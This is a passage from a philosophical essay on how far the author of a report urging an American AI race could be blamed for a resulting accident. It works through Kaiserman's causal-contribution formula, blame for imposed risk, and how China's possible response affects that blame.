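The 1/5 in the example is the chance that the accident would not have happened without the report, and it doesn't measure the author's blame either. By the but-for test, either the report made the difference or it didn't, and we don't know which. Someone who thinks there is one chance in five that a man committed a murder should not hold him responsible for a fifth of a murder. Similarly, a critic who knew only these figures should not say that the author caused the deaths, since he probably didn't.

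### Sharing damages

Courts often do have a fixed amount to divide, because the victim has lost a certain sum. In *Partial Liability* (2017), Kaiserman argues that a defendant should be liable for a loss only to the degree that his wrongdoing contributed to it. He had developed a way to measure that contribution in *Causal Contribution* (2016) and in his doctoral thesis, *Cause and Context* (2016).

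Kaiserman accepts that causation is all or nothing, but thinks that contributions to it come in degrees. Two people who join hands around a tree surround it together, and the one with longer arms contributes more. His formula applies to a set of causes that were together sufficient for an effect, with none of them redundant. If C₁ to Cₙ are the causes and E is the effect, then:

contribution of C₁ = P(E | C₁) ÷ [P(E | C₁) + P(E | C₂) + … + P(E | Cₙ)]

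Here P(E | C₁) is the chance of the effect given the first cause, and the contributions always add up to 1. He later changes the formula to use the chance of the effect if an outside intervention had produced the cause, which removes misleading correlations.

To apply this to the report, we first need the chance of an accident given the report, which is 0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.029. Suppose the report combined with an election that brought in sympathetic senators and a laboratory's decision to skip a test. If the chance of an accident was 0.04 given the election and 0.05 given the skipped test, the report contributed 0.029 ÷ (0.029 + 0.04 + 0.05), or about 24 percent.

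This looks like the 1/5 above, but it measures how much the report contributed to the accident. Kaiserman's formula applies only after we have established that the report was a cause. He distinguishes it from a rule that divides damages according to the probability that each defendant was a cause.

The formula has several problems as a measure of blame. If the accident had also needed a fourth cause, which gave it a chance of 0.05, and the other figures stayed the same, the author's share would fall to about 17 percent, even though he wrote the same report for the same reasons. The result also depends on what we count as a cause. In Kaiserman's own example, a driver's drunkenness might contribute 0.6 to a crash if the only other cause we list is a rainstorm, but much less if we add the design of the tyres and the slope of the road.

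The list also omits the vote, because the formula allows no redundant causes and including the vote would make the report and the election that led to the vote redundant. The formula compares causes that combined with one another, so it can't easily divide responsibility for a harm between an author and the officials who acted on his advice.

In *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, Carolina Sartorio doubts that any such measure can settle who is liable to what. She discusses theorists of war who say that civilians are not legitimate targets because they contribute very little to an unjust war. This assumes that causation comes in degrees, which she denies. If contributing more means coming closer to being sufficient for the death, each of the two gunmen contributes more when either bullet would kill. If it means being more necessary, each contributes more when the victim could survive one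 bullet but not two. We would have to choose between these measures before giving anyone a share.

Even for damages, the shares can add up to more than the loss. Kaiserman describes a committee that unanimously refuses to replace dangerous equipment, which then injures an employee. The chair has two votes and the three other members have one each, so several combinations of members could have carried the motion. On Kaiserman's assumptions about how they were likely to vote, the employee could claim up to 58 percent of his losses from the chair and up to 42 percent from each of the others. Those shares total 184 percent, but the claims end once the employee has recovered his losses, so the limit depends on how much he lost rather than on how much the members did wrong.

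Two people can both deserve severe blame for the same injury, but the total damages they pay are limited to the victim's loss, because a victim who collected twice would make a profit. Under the traditional rule of joint and several liability, a victim may also recover the whole loss from any one of the wrongdoers. A company may therefore have to pay more because the other company responsible has no money, without being any more to blame.

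Lawyers disagree about why damages should be divided. Gardner, whom Kaiserman quotes, thought that corrective justice, which requires a wrongdoer to undo a wrong, "knows only addition and subtraction". He regarded division as a matter of distributive justice, which concerns how to spread benefits and burdens fairly. Kaiserman thinks corrective justice can justify division too, since someone who contributed 40 percent to a harm has a duty to contribute 40 percent towards repairing it. English courts also take blameworthiness into account, but Kaiserman leaves it out of the calculation because he thinks punishing wrongdoers is a job for the criminal law.

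*From Individual to Collective Responsibility* (2019) calls the moral version of Kaiserman's rule the Dilution Principle, under which each member of a responsible group is morally responsible in proportion to his causal contribution. A proportional rule gives wrongdoers a reason to recruit accomplices. Kaiserman considers a man who persuades a friend to help him kill someone. Each inflicts half the injuries, so each would owe only half the damages. He suggests, as one solution, treating the conspirators as a single group agent. That would apply to an author who plotted with officials, but most authors and officials act separately.

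### Blame for the risk

We can also blame the author for the risk he took, whatever the outcome. If he had no good reason to add 0.003 to the chance of an accident, he was wrong to do so, and he is equally to blame whether the accident happens or Congress rejects the programme. *Causation in the Law* notes that criminal law treats some conduct this way, covering attempts and conspiracies even when they fail.

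Even a risk of 0.003 matters if the accident would kill 10,000 people, because the report then adds an average of 30 deaths. But the example leaves out any good the programme might do. If enactment reduced the chance of an equally deadly war by 0.04, the report would save a net ten lives on average, even though it makes an accident more likely. So we have to judge the author by both the benefits and the dangers he had reason to expect when he wrote.

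This approach explains much of our tendency to blame the last person most. Bazargan-Forward points out that in a simple chain, the earlier person imposes a smaller risk, because his act may not lead to the later one. In the example, enactment adds 0.03 to the chance of an accident, ten times what the report adds. If everyone was equally careless, Congress as a whole imposed a much greater risk than the author did, and we don't need to suppose that its vote removed his blame.

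The earlier person sometimes takes the greater risk, however. In another of Bazargan-Forward's examples, a person's act has a 95 percent chance of prompting someone dangerous to act, who would then have a 95 percent chance of causing harm. Otherwise, it prompts someone safer, who would have only a 5 percent chance of causing harm. The first person therefore creates a risk of about 90 percent, but if the safer person is the one who acts, that second person creates a risk of only 5 percent. Similarly, an author might write for a reckless agency and be lucky enough that a careful one takes up his proposal.

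Blaming people for risks also has a practical advantage, because a critic can do it now, before any accident, without having to find out whether the report made the difference. Anyone who accepts outcome luck can still add blame for the deaths if the report led to them.

### If China responds

China's leaders might answer the American programme with a crash programme of their own. A rival government's free decision would then also come between the report and an accident. Suppose enactment raises the chance of a Chinese programme from 0.40 to 0.60, and a Chinese programme adds 0.03 to the chance of an accident. The table shows how much risk the report adds, depending on how we account for China's decision.

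| How China's decision enters | Calculation | Risk added by the report |
|---|---|---|
| The original figures already allowed for it | 0.10 × 0.03 | 0.003 |
| The accident can happen only through a Chinese programme | 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.03 | 0.0006 |
| As above, but China is certain to race if America does, and otherwise certain not to | 0.10 × 1 × 0.03 | 0.003 |
| It creates a further danger, on top of the one from the American programme | 0.10 × (0.03 + 0.20 × 0.03) | 0.0036 |

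If the accident can happen only through China, the chance that the report made the difference also falls. Suppose Congress enacts the programme, China launches its own and the accident happens. There is a 1/3 chance that China would not have launched its programme without the American one, so the chance that the report made the difference is 1/3 × 1/3 × 3/5 = 1/15.

Adding a free decision to the story doesn't always reduce the risk. If the original estimate already accounted for everything people might do after enactment, mentioning China only adds detail about how the harm could come about. An author is no less to blame because a historian discovers six more meetings between the vote and the accident. A predictable decision may leave the risk unchanged, and one that creates a new danger increases it.

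Under the autonomy doctrine, one free and informed vote in Congress is enough to relieve the author of blame. Blame does not shrink a little with each further decision, so China's decision adds nothing to his defence. That decision matters more to the American officials, who could say that the Chinese made their own choice. Under Williams's version of the doctrine, this defence is weaker if the officials put China's leaders under stress. Officials who announce that America will dominate the world's most important technology should expect that China's leaders may feel threatened.

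In "Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility" (1985), Zimmerman concluded that there is "nothing special about intervening agents" in deciding who is responsible. He tentatively suggested that they seem to matter because other people's actions are often hard to foresee and control, which makes the consequences of our own actions harder to foresee and control. On this view, a long chain of decisions protects an author from blame only if it made the result harder for him to predict.

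Bazargan-Forward compares two careless employees of a construction company. One leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and damages property. The other forgets to lock the parking brake when a gale is due, and the wind pushes the bulldozer into something. Bazargan-Forward thinks the vandal's involvement doesn't in itself make the first employee's conduct any less bad. But unlike the wind, the vandal wrongs the employee, by using his mistake for a purpose the employee rejects and leaving him liable for the damage. An author might have a similar complaint against officials who used his framing for a policy he opposed, but he would have none against officials who adopted the programme he asked for.

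Harms that depend on a long chain of decisions are harder to foresee, partly because errors multiply. An author who overestimates each of three probabilities by 50% will overestimate the final risk more than threefold, and he could just as easily underestimate it. He may also fail to imagine one of the steps. It is therefore harder to show that he was negligent about a harm several decisions away, even if he didn't consider any of those decisions carefully.

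A race author, though, would find it hard to claim that he never thought China might react, since his argument is about how China behaves. He might instead say that China will race whatever America does. In the example, the chance of a Chinese programme would then be the same with or without the American one, so the report would add no risk through China. This is a good defence if he is right, but if he is wrong, we have to ask how carefully he examined the evidence before relying on it.

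Some race advocates have described the danger themselves. In a 2025 paper quoted by Rendall and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former NSCAI chair Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who ran the "AI War" advertisement, warned that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. The warning came four years after the NSCAI's final report, so it doesn't show what Schmidt foresaw in 2021. But neither he nor Wang could now call this an unimaginable result of telling governments to race.

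It is harder to establish whether race talk could cause the race it describes. Rendall and colleagues think it could. They argue from the security dilemma, in which the steps one country takes to protect itself frighten its rival into doing the same. The fear would be especially strong if leaders believed that the first country to reach superintelligence could dominate the others. Rendall and colleagues also see less secrecy and fewer technology controls today than in the nuclear arms race, and they take America's repeated loosening of its chip controls as a sign that even the American government has not raced consistently.

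This mechanism is plausible, but they do not estimate how likely it is, and the 0.40 and 0.60 in the example are invented. They cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. China's talk came after years of American race talk, but also after the chip controls and rapid progress in AI, either of which might explain it. A critic who says that race advocates provoked China would need evidence of what its leaders were responding to.

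American officials could also make a Chinese response less likely after the law passed. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing AI safety research, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They think this would signal that America wanted to cooperate, and it would help even if China kept racing, since no country gains when a rival loses control of its AI. Officials who had this option and ignored it would be at fault for doing so. An author who had urged them to share such research would have tried to reduce the risk his report created.

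Chinese officials can also read American reports directly. If a report alarmed them before Congress had voted on anything, their response would not depend on any American official's decision. The report's author could still say that China's leaders chose freely, but he would have to explain why a choice made out of fear of his proposal should clear him of blame.
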